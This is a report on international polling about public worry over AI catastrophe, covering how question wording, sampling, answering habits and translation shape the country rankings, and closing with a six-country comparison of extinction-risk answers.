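# How Worry About AI Catastrophe Differs Between Countries: The Survey Evidence

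## What the surveys measure and why countries might differ

In most international polls, people in Canada, Australia and the United States rank among the most worried about artificial intelligence (AI), and people in China, Japan and South Korea among the least. Some of this worry is about AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. It is harder to tell whether fear of catastrophe follows the same national pattern, because pollsters seldom ask about it outside a few countries.

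The polling company Ipsos has compared countries every year since 2022. For its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) asked adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". In Canada and Australia 67% agreed, compared with 64% in the United States, 40% in both China and South Korea, and 31% in Japan. Excitement, which Ipsos measured with a separate item, ran from 26% in Canada to 83% in China. Net worry, the share who are nervous minus the share who are excited, was 41 points in Canada, 31 in the United States and minus 43 in China.

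Gallup polling asked different questions and found a related pattern. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, but that worry was high in Western ones. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A senior Gallup scientist told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also rank near the top for worry, though he had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

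### Three kinds of question

None of these figures shows how many people expect a catastrophe, because Ipsos and Gallup ask general sentiment questions, which cover feelings towards AI overall. Measuring expectations of catastrophe takes an extinction question or a loss-of-control question. An extinction question asks directly whether AI could end or destroy humanity, for instance how likely it is to wipe people out within a century. A loss-of-control question asks about AI systems acting beyond human control, whether or not people die out.

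General sentiment questions differ in what they ask about. The Ipsos question is about products and services. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The research consultancy GlobeScan asks people to rate the seriousness of a list of possible global problems. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* words the relevant item as "The dangers of artificial intelligence". Respondents decide which dangers to think of, and GlobeScan's commentary on the answers is mostly about jobs.

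Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a 2025 catalogue of polls, groups questions about catastrophe under several headings. Five questions on perceptions of extinction risk show 28.2% agreement, 13 on concern about extinction or catastrophe show 49.2%, and 12 on concern about loss of control and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) show 61.6%. The polls differ in country and wording, so these percentages are not directly comparable. Some of the differences may still be real, because a person can be concerned about extinction without expecting it, just as people insure their houses against fires they think unlikely.

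Someone can be nervous about AI without believing it will cause a catastrophe, or believe it will without being nervous. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews that illustrate this. Gallup spoke to 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025, before finalising its questions. Asked what AI was, participants generally talked about chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots can be nervous about work, privacy or scams without ever having thought about extinction. One British participant had little personal worry but did worry about jobs, especially for people early in their careers.

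A South African participant proudly called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company, but he was also afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". He reasoned that a system that knows how people think also knows their weaknesses. He might well have told Ipsos that AI products excite him, and only a question about extinction would have revealed his fear. Answers also depend on what period people have in mind. Someone at ease with today's products may expect disaster from systems that do not exist yet, while an Indian participant in the Gallup interviews thought that AI felt dangerous now and might become better.

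Gallup drafted a question that made people choose between feeling hopeful and worried. Participants resisted it (one Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried), so Gallup replaced it with a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling. Ipsos also asks about nervousness and excitement separately, which shows a difference that net worry hides. India and Japan both had a net worry of minus 16 in 2026, but 63% of Indian respondents were nervous and 79% excited, compared with 31% and 47% in Japan. Indians may have stronger feelings of both kinds about AI, or they may agree more readily with survey statements in general, and researchers can't tell which from the net figure.

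### The main survey series

The survey series also differ in how pollsters find respondents. Some use probability samples, in which pollsters select people at random so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Others use online panels, made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In poorer countries, panel members are more urban, educated and connected than the population as a whole.

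Online surveys can use randomly selected participants rather than volunteers. In the United States, Pew recruits a standing panel from a random sample of home addresses, which gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Until mid-2024, Pew ran the panel's surveys entirely online and supplied tablets and data plans to members without internet at home. Pew Research Center (2025) also used a probability-based panel in Australia. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,320 US adults, used one as well.

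*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's latest international results. Pew interviewed national samples by telephone, face to face and online in spring 2026, and *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Pew Research Center) describes the method. The British research firm Public First also polled internationally in 2026, and *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) summarises the results. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears in that poll, alongside job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

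| Series | Size and dates | Who pays | How pollsters reach people | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 32 countries, 23,532 adults, March to April 2026 | Ipsos; no outside sponsor named | Online | General sentiment |
| Lippert, for Pew | 37 countries, over 50,000 people, February to June 2026 | The Pew Charitable Trusts | Telephone, face to face and online | General sentiment |
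| Gallup World Poll | 37 countries reported so far, 140 planned, 2026 | Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft | Telephone or face to face in most countries | General sentiment |
| Public First, in Zhang and Johnson | 15 countries, over 18,000 people, 2026 | Not given | Not given | General sentiment; loss of control among the fears reported |
| GlobeScan | 33 markets, 31,960 people, July to August 2025 | No sponsor named | Online | General sentiment, about "dangers" |

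Technology companies pay for part of this research. Microsoft partnered with Gallup on one survey, and Google commissioned another from Ipsos (2026), which interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. A sponsor may have a say in the questions, so it could influence what the public learns without distorting any answers. The Gallup and Microsoft survey covers awareness, use, emotional response, expected impact and trust, but not fear of catastrophe. Gault reported that the trust in question is trust in AI "to provide accurate information".

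Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries and about 500 in each of the other 17, including South Korea. It considers its samples in Canada, Australia, the United States, Japan and South Korea representative of adults under 75. In mainland China, India and 13 other countries, Ipsos says its respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and it advises readers to treat them as the "connected" segment of each country.

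It is hard to say whether this makes worry look higher or lower than it is. Ipsos found that people with higher incomes are the least nervous about AI, so a well-off sample should understate worry. But it also found the most nervousness among people under 35, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. It gives the example of Nigeria in a workplace survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The university and KPMG say that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This is some reassurance, though such controls cannot correct for other differences between people who join panels and people who do not.

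Chance error is a smaller problem. Ipsos puts the precision of its polls at plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500, and the gap in nervousness between Canada and Japan is 36 points. The choice of question can affect a country's rank much more than chance error. In Thailand, 61% told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous, one of the higher figures in the survey. In GlobeScan's results, only 12% of Thais called the dangers of AI "very serious", tied with Japan for the lowest share in 33 markets. GlobeScan reported only on Generation Z (people born from about the late 1990s), and its fieldwork took place about eight months earlier, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a change in rank. More probably, many Thais are nervous about AI but don't consider it a very serious global problem.

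The largest gap in the survey evidence is Chinese opinion. Public First did not poll in China, South Korea or Australia, and Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries had no Chinese sample. Ipsos includes mainland China, but its tables show no Chinese results for 2023 or 2024, and in 2026 it dropped the country from its items on AI-generated political advertisements and national defence. Stanford HAI, which compiles international polling on AI each year, obtained Chinese figures for 2025 from Ipsos and noted that they might not appear in the company's published reports.

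Questions about extinction are even rarer than data from China. The 2026 AI Monitor has no questions about extinction or loss of control. When Ready Research made its catalogue, questions on concern about extinction or catastrophe came from three organisations and covered 10 countries, as did questions on superintelligence and loss of control. Questions on the perceived risk of extinction covered two countries. For most of the countries that rank low on worry, nobody has directly measured whether people expect a catastrophe, so claims that they do not are based on answers to general sentiment questions.

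### Four explanations and what each predicts

Exposure to English-language debate could explain the gap. Much of the argument that AI might end humanity has taken place in English, including two widely publicised warnings in 2023, so people who follow news in English have heard reasons for fear that others have not. If exposure is the cause, English-speaking countries should report the most worry, whatever their economic prospects, and the gap should be widest on questions about extinction and loss of control. In other countries, people who follow English-language media should worry more than those who don't. Ipsos marks an "Anglosphere" cluster on its chart of nervousness and excitement. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found distrust of AI concentrated in the English-speaking developed world, using a measure based mainly on trust in AI brands.

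Cultural explanations attribute the differences to religion, fiction and older ideas about people and machines. The best known is the robot-friendly culture thesis, the claim that Japanese religion and fiction make people in Japan less afraid of robots and AI than Westerners are. If culture is the cause, people in countries with a shared tradition should give similar answers even when the countries' incomes differ. Differences between countries should change slowly and persist even among experts, such as AI researchers who read the same papers but grew up in different countries.

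Economic optimism could reduce worry, because people who think AI will make them or their country richer have a reason to welcome it. Worry should then be lowest where hopes are highest, and within any one country optimists should worry less than pessimists. The effect should be stronger on general sentiment questions than on extinction questions, because a better job market does not protect against extinction. In the AI Monitor, 77% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy within three to five years, against 14% of Canadians. Southern (2026) reported in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs. Ipsos suggests a variant of this explanation, in which countries divide by whether they want to protect the status quo or change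 it, rather than by wealth.

Finally, some or all of the gap could come from the surveys themselves. Panels reach different parts of the population in different countries, a word such as "nervous" may have no exact equivalent in another language, habits of answering vary, and some people may keep unwelcome opinions to themselves. If so, the gap should shrink, or the ranking should change, when pollsters alter the sample, the answer format or the wording, and a country with low scores on AI should also have low scores on unrelated worries. General mood might produce a similar pattern. The Gallup scientist who spoke to Gault suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry it into their answers about AI, and added that Gallup's data cannot separate that stress from worry about AI.

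More than one of these causes may be at work, and in several countries they all predict the same level of worry. Canadians mostly get their news in English, belong to the Western cultural tradition and expect little economic benefit from AI, so exposure, culture and economics could explain a high Canadian score equally well. Countries where the predictions conflict are more useful for telling the causes apart. India has a large English-language press, which suggests high worry, but 65% of its respondents in the AI Monitor expected AI to help the economy, which suggests low worry. In both Japan and the United States, that share was 24%. If economic optimism explained everything, worry should be about equal in the two countries, whereas the robot-friendly culture thesis predicts much less worry in Japan.

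## How wording, translation and answering habits change the results

In polls taken within four months of each other in 2026, the share of Americans who worry about AI ending humanity, or expect it to, ranges from 27% to 73%. That 46-point spread is wider than the 36-point gap between Canada and Japan in the Ipsos figures on nervousness. Most of the spread probably comes from differences between the questions. If wording can move the American figure that far, a gap between two countries means little unless people in both answered the same question, understood it the same way and used the answer scale similarly.

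### American polls on extinction

The lowest figure, 27%, comes from an American magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It is the share who called human extinction because of AI likely. In mid-September, a Public First poll for the news outlet Politico asked people in the United States and five other countries how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Among Americans, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The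 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Two polls by the research company YouGov fall in between. YouGov (2026) asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an earlier survey for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

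| Poll | Date and sample | Event in the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025; 1,770 adults | AI destroying humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
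| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | Advanced AI destroying humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults | Future AI that "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Voters who call extinction likely expect it to happen, but Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be concerned about something that "could potentially" threaten humanity's survival. That wording includes threats that are merely possible and that humanity would probably survive. Quinnipiac also didn't specify who would be behind the threat. When it asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many of the 73% who were concerned may have had misuse in mind.

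The headline figure also depends on which answers the pollster adds together. Without the 26% who chose "moderate", the Politico figure falls from 63% to 37%, almost the same as the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. The two September polls differ mainly in how many people with milder views their totals include.

All three headline figures could reflect the same beliefs. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had earlier asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% would not call extinction likely, might well call the risk moderate, and has an obvious reason to be concerned. To confirm this, a pollster would have to ask the same people all three questions.

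Offering a "not sure" option matters too. In YouGov's 2026 poll 18% took it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split in the same proportions as everyone else, its figure would have been 54% instead of 45%, which would have closed about a third of the gap between the two polls.

None of this fully explains why 53% called AI's destruction of humanity likely in one poll and 27% called extinction likely in another. The 53%, from Yahoo News, includes people who answered "somewhat likely", and YouGov asked the question as part of a series about what AI might do. In the same series, according to Android Central, 63% said AI was likely to escape human control and 60% said it was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. Since 60 and 53 add up to 113, at least 13% of respondents thought AI was likely both to help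 solve such problems and to destroy humanity. Some of them may see both as real possibilities, and others may have agreed with each item out of habit.

Real changes in opinion may account for some of the spread. On 8 September, shortly before the Politico and Quinnipiac polls, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning, according to SmarterArticles. YouGov's question on the end of the human race is the best check, because the company has kept the wording constant. The share who were concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026. A later YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, found that concern had risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Concern probably rose during 2026, but by much less than the gap between the lowest and highest polls.

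Small changes around a question often make no difference. YouGov's first poll on the subject, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, drew criticism because an earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people and moved that question later. The second poll began with human extinction in general, listed eight possible causes besides AI, and asked about concern only if respondents had not called extinction by AI impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

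A different scale and a time limit had a much larger effect. Rethink Priorities repeated parts of the YouGov survey with 2,444 US adults that same month. In YouGov's survey, which set no time limit, 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause extinction. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Its scale also included "slightly likely", which suits people who see a small but real chance and might otherwise have chosen "somewhat likely".

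Rethink Priorities also objected to the word "concerned", which a respondent could take to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it makes them anxious. When the researchers asked instead how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% answered a little or not at all. The results from The Argument also suggest that people can think extinction likely without making AI a priority. Among its voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, and about 2% did both. Only 6% put AI in their top two at all, so most of them apparently had other reasons.

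Even more people cite AI as a threat when the question names it. In Britain, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 adults in summer 2024 and asked them to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, it estimated that 9% of answers mentioned AI or robots. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list of causes, 17% chose them. But more people named climate change unprompted (58%) than picked it from YouGov's list (38%). People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it and feel silly writing it down.

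Some answers to prompted questions are logically inconsistent. In the 2023 poll, YouGov found 43% concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but 46% concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about a specific cause should be at least as concerned about extinction in general. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A detailed scenario is easier to picture, so it seems more likely than the broader category that contains it. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. This was also slightly lower than the figure for AI, although a gap this small could be chance.

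Countries may rank differently on whether people name AI as a cause of human extinction than on how nervous AI makes them. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, used an open question about causes of extinction, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. In the Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans and 47% of Dutch respondents said AI products made them nervous. However, the percentages naming AI are too small to establish that the rankings differ.

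### Countries that change places

Italy's rank differs widely between surveys. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Italian adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which tied Italy with the United States for first. In the Ipsos survey, Italy ranked 23rd of 32 countries for nervousness. Among young adults in the GlobeScan survey, it was third from the bottom of 33 markets, tied with China. The table compares the two larger surveys for some of the countries they share.

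| Country | Nervous, Ipsos 2026 | Excited, Ipsos 2026 | Net worry | Dangers of AI "very serious", Generation Z, GlobeScan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 26% | 41 | 27% |
| Australia | 67% | 36% | 31 | 34% |
| United States | 64% | 33% | 31 | 40% |
| India | 63% | 79% | −16 | 40% |
| Britain | 62% | 29% | 33 | 30% |
| Thailand | 61% | 77% | −16 | 12% |
| South Africa | 53% | 68% | −15 | 39% |
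| Italy | 45% | 47% | −2 | 13% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 76% | −33 | 39% |
| South Korea | 40% | 74% | −34 | 21% |
| China | 40% | 83% | −43 | 13% |
| Poland | 37% | 44% | −7 | 31% |
| Japan | 31% | 47% | −16 | 12% |

Canada ranks first for nervousness in the Ipsos survey but is in the middle of GlobeScan's list. Indonesia and Poland are in the bottom quarter of the Ipsos ranking but among GlobeScan's eight most worried markets. The United States and Australia are high on both measures, and China and Japan are low on both. So the gap between those two pairs remains even when the question is very different, but most countries in between change position.

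Respondents' ages could explain some of these changes, but older people are not consistently more or less worried than younger people. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But when YouGov asked people in 2026 which words described their feelings about AI, 39% of under-30s picked "concerned", compared with 53% of those aged 65 and over and 47% of all respondents.

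GlobeScan's figures all describe Generation Z, so age can change a country's rank only if the gap between young and old differs between countries. Among the young, 13% of Italians and 40% of Americans call the dangers very serious. If Generation Z makes up a fifth of Italian adults, 47% of older Italians would have to call the dangers very serious for the share among all Italian adults to reach 40%. That would be a very large gap between young and old. Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, people under 35 are only two points more nervous than the average. Age could plausibly move Italy or Thailand a few places, but it is unlikely to move them from one end of the ranking to the other.

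Chance could also move countries a few places in the ranking. GlobeScan's total sample averages about 970 people per market. If a fifth of them belonged to Generation Z, Italy's 13% would have a margin of error of about five points. Italy is therefore hard to distinguish from France or Sweden, both at 18%, but easy to distinguish from the United States.

Timing explains only part of the mismatch for Thailand. In 2025, when GlobeScan did its fieldwork, 52% of Thais told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, nine points fewer than in 2026. But Thailand was already in the upper half of the Ipsos ranking in 2025.

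Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so a country with little excitement can rank high without much fear. GlobeScan's published figure counts only people who chose the strongest of four answers. An Italian who finds AI slightly more worrying than exciting, and thinks its dangers are "somewhat serious", would count as worried in Pew's figures but not in GlobeScan's.

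### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on the question. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, others favour the middle of a scale, and others prefer its ends. If one of these habits is more common in one country than another, it can make the two countries' opinions look different when they are the same, or hide a real difference.

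Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) measured two of these habits in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students*. They gave questions with seven-point scales to about 5,000 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States, and counted how often each group chose the midpoint and the two ends. Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and American students chose the ends most often. Within each country, students who held more individualistic values used the ends more and the midpoint less. But the differences were small and rarely changed how the countries' average scores compared.

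*Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (Harzing, 2006) compared students in 26 countries and found that answering habits varied with national culture, including how readily people accept hierarchy and how much they value the group over the individual. Language also had an effect. People who answered in English as a foreign language chose the middle more often and gave fewer extreme answers than those who answered in their native language. The study is old and used students, so it is better evidence that such habits exist than of how large they are among adults today.

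These habits affect the AI surveys differently. A tendency to choose or avoid extreme answers would distort GlobeScan's figure the most, because it counts only one end of the scale. If young Japanese people tend to avoid the strongest answer and young Americans don't, some of the gap between 12% and 40% comes from that habit rather than from views about AI. Pew's question does not encourage blanket agreement, but people who prefer middle answers can choose "equally concerned and excited." In the Ipsos survey, people who tend to agree with statements can say yes to both "AI makes me nervous" and "AI makes me excited."

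Other answers in the Ipsos survey give some idea of how readily people in each country agree with statements in general. In India, 81% agreed with a statement that is not about AI, "I trust people not to discriminate or show bias towards any group". This was the highest share of any country, while Japan's 28% was the second lowest. Japan also had the lowest shares agreeing that companies should have to disclose their use of AI (68%) and claiming a good understanding of AI (48%). Attitudes to AI alone don't easily explain both results, because wanting disclosure suggests caution while claiming understanding suggests confidence. On the nervousness item, 14% of Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 4% in India.

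A habit of agreeing with survey statements cannot explain the high figures in English-speaking countries, because people with that habit would agree with the other statements too. Canadians are the most likely to agree that AI makes them nervous but the least likely to agree that it excites them, and only a third say they trust people not to discriminate.

### Measurement invariance and net worry

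Researchers call the condition for a fair comparison measurement invariance: people in two countries who hold the same attitude give the same answers. A simple equation describes how an attitude becomes an answer:

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + *e*

Here *a* is the answer people tend to give whatever they feel, *b* is how strongly their answers respond to the attitude, and *e* is random error. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in both countries. If *b* is the same but *a* is not, the gap between their average answers is the difference in *a* plus *b* times the difference in attitude. People in one country could then score higher without feeling differently.

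To check for invariance, researchers need several questions about the same attitude, because a high average on a single question could come from a high *a* or from a strong attitude. They estimate *a* and *b* for each question in each country, then see whether a model with the same values in every country fits the answers about as well as one in which the values differ. Ipsos asks only one question about nervousness, so researchers cannot test its figures this way.

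Net worry uses excitement as a crude estimate of the habit of agreeing, and subtracts it from nervousness. In India, 63% of respondents are nervous about AI and 79% are excited, compared with 31% and 47% in Japan. India looks far more worried on nervousness alone, but net worry is the same in both countries (63 − 79 = −16 for India and 31 − 47 = −16 for Japan). If Indian respondents are simply 32 points readier to agree with any statement, that habit explains the whole gap on both items, and the two countries feel the same about AI.

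The correction moves India from fifth place on nervousness to joint 24th on net worry, and Japan from 31st to joint 24th, level with India and Thailand. The six English-speaking countries stay in the top seven on both measures, so something that affects both survey items equally cannot explain their position.

The correction works only if the habit of agreeing adds the same number of points to both items, and the Ipsos data give some reason to doubt that it does. India and Japan are 53 points apart on trusting people not to discriminate, but only 15 points apart on disclosure (83% and 68%). If people in both countries want disclosure equally, the habit of agreeing accounts for about 15 points of difference, leaving 17 of the 32 points on nervousness unexplained. That estimate may be too low, because agreement on disclosure is high everywhere and a habit of agreeing has less room to raise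 it. The other items could also reflect real differences in trust or knowledge. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that the habit of agreeing probably explains part of the gap between India and Japan, but not necessarily all of it.

Net worry also treats excitement as the opposite of nervousness, which can mislead when the two are separate feelings. Germans and South Koreans are almost equally nervous, at 41% and 40%, but twice as many South Koreans are excited, so net worry is 4 in Germany and −34 in South Korea. Reading net worry as a measure of fear would wrongly suggest that Germans are much more afraid. Net worry would be zero both in a country where everyone is nervous and excited and in one where nobody has any feelings about AI.

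Subtraction also doesn't correct for a habit of choosing the middle option or giving no answer. That habit lowers both percentages, which pulls net worry towards zero and makes a country's opinion look more evenly balanced than it is. Net worry doesn't show how many people fear catastrophe either, because people who are excited about AI products can still fear extinction.

### Translation and question testing

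Differences in *a* can also come from translation, if a word in one language sounds more alarming than its nearest equivalent in another. Chinese, Japanese and Korean each have at least two words a translator might use for human extinction. The ordinary words for a species dying out are 灭绝 (*mièjué*) in Chinese, 絶滅 (*zetsumetsu*) in Japanese and 멸종 (*myeoljong*) in Korean. A translator might instead use 灭亡 (*mièwáng*), 滅亡 (*metsubō*) or 멸망 (*myeolmang*), which people also use for the fall of a state or civilisation. These are more dramatic but less exact, since a civilisation can fall and leave survivors. The English phrase "destroy humanity" is similarly inexact, because it does not necessarily mean that everyone dies.

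"Existential risk" is harder to translate. One Chinese version is 存在风险 (*cúnzài fēngxiǎn*), but 存在 is also the ordinary verb "to exist", so a sentence meant to call AI an existential risk can read as "AI has risks", which almost anyone could agree with. Another version, 生存风险 (*shēngcún fēngxiǎn*), means a risk to survival and can also apply to a struggling company. The Japanese 実存的リスク (*jitsuzonteki risuku*) and the Korean 실존적 위험 (*siljonjeok wiheom*) use an adjective from existentialist philosophy, which may puzzle people who don't know the term. The Japanese alternative 存亡リスク (*sonbō risuku*, "survival-or-ruin risk") is clearer but not an everyday phrase.

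The usual Chinese word for "loss of control" is 失控 (*shīkòng*), which also describes a skidding car, a spreading fire or a lost temper. Japanese translators can choose 制御不能 (*seigyo funō*), a technical term meaning "uncontrollable", or 暴走 (*bōsō*), which suggests a machine running wild. Korean has a similar pair in 통제 불능 (*tongje bulleung*) and 폭주 (*pokju*). The more vivid word in each pair suggests a sudden and violent malfunction. People could also lose control gradually, by handing decisions to systems that work as intended, and a question about machines running wild would not measure that fear.

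Translation can also affect answers to general sentiment questions. A Japanese translation of "nervous" could use 緊張 (*kinchō*), the tension people feel before an exam, or 不安 (*fuan*), unease about what may happen. The second fits AI better and might well get more agreement.

Researchers usually check a translated question by back-translation. One translator puts the question into the new language, a second who has not seen the original puts it back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches plain mistakes, such as a Chinese sentence that comes back as "AI has risks". It is worse at catching differences in how strong words sound. Both 絶滅 and 滅亡 could come back as "extinction", and 暴走 as "going out of control", so the English versions would match even though the original words give different impressions. A pollster could measure the effect by randomly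 giving half of a Japanese sample one word and half the other. Any difference in agreement beyond chance would then come from the word.

Researchers can also use cognitive interviews, in which participants explain what they took a question to mean and how they arrived at an answer. Gallup's 48 interviews, which included people who did not use AI, led to several changes. Lau and Nugroho report that an abstract definition of AI, as technology that lets computers do things that usually need human thinking, confused people more than it helped them. Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and with the names of AI tools familiar in each country.

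That definition is easier to understand, but it may also affect the answers, because it directs people towards chatbots and image generators rather than the future systems that worry people who fear extinction. Other definitions might increase worry. Rethink Priorities found that 31% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, whereas a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier had found 41%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of more frightening machines, although the two polls also offered different answer options.

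Gallup also dropped the choice between hopeful and worried because participants would not choose, although according to Lau and Nugroho the question had produced fuller and more thoughtful answers than other general ones. The yes-or-no questions that replaced it let people report mixed feelings and have no midpoint or extreme answer for them to favour. But a person who tends to agree can now say yes to both happy and worried, which the original question would have prevented. Gallup skips the attitude questions for people who have never heard of AI, so in countries where many have not, its results describe the better-informed part of the public, much as Ipsos's online panels in India reach mainly connected people.

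As the World Poll proceeds, Gallup plans to check whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers. It held no test interviews in China, Japan or South Korea, and the questions it describes concern awareness, use and feelings, not extinction or loss of control. No published study appears to have tested whether questions about AI catastrophe work the same way in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

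## Six Western countries and the effect of English-language debate

Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico is the best test so far of whether English speakers fear AI catastrophe more than other Westerners do. Over three days, the firm put the same questions online to more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. (GZERO Media (2026) notes that the firm has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group.) All six countries are rich democracies with a broadly shared religious and literary tradition, and English is the main language in three of them, so differences between them are easier to trace to language than differences between, say, Canada and China.

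### The extinction question in six countries

Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as almost certain, significant, moderate, very low or non-existent. Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country chose moderate or higher. The table shows the six-country results from Vesti.az alongside results for the United States from The Express Tribune and for France from Levy (2026), *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel*.

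| Answer | United States | France | Six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction almost certain | 17% | 12.2% | 12% on average |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 26.6% | 25.8% on average |
| At least a moderate risk | 63% | 62.3% | 55% to 65% |
| Pause development | 48% | 48.3% | 45.1% to 50.8% |
| Keep developing | 31% | 33.4% | 30.6% to 39.8% |

The American and French totals are less than a point apart, although most French people follow the news in French. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, reports that only Germans and Spaniards were markedly less likely to see the risk. The 65% must therefore come from Canada or Britain, and the 55% from Germany or Spain. On those figures, the three English-speaking countries average roughly four to seven points higher than the other three, a modest gap that is nearly all due to Germany and Spain.

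French and American respondents also had similar views of the AI leaders who warn of human extinction. About half in each country thought these leaders believe what they say, and about a quarter thought the warnings were marketing. That second share was higher among French people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2%.

Americans stand out on the strongest answer, "almost certain", which 17% of them chose. The average across the six countries is 12%, so the other five must average about 11%. Canada and Britain could match the American figure only if Germany and Spain averaged about 4%, which seems unlikely when more than half of people there see at least a moderate risk. Near-certainty about destruction is therefore probably more common among Americans than among English speakers in general. Part of the difference may come from a tendency to choose the ends of a scale, which has been seen among American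 students.

Support for pausing AI development varied by less than six points between the six countries when Public First asked people to choose between a pause to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI is already good enough, and continuing for the sake of the benefits. The level of support depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five American polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report from the Protestant news agency epd, describes a large majority for a slowdown in Germany. Public First's figures may be lower because its question mentioned the benefits people would give up.

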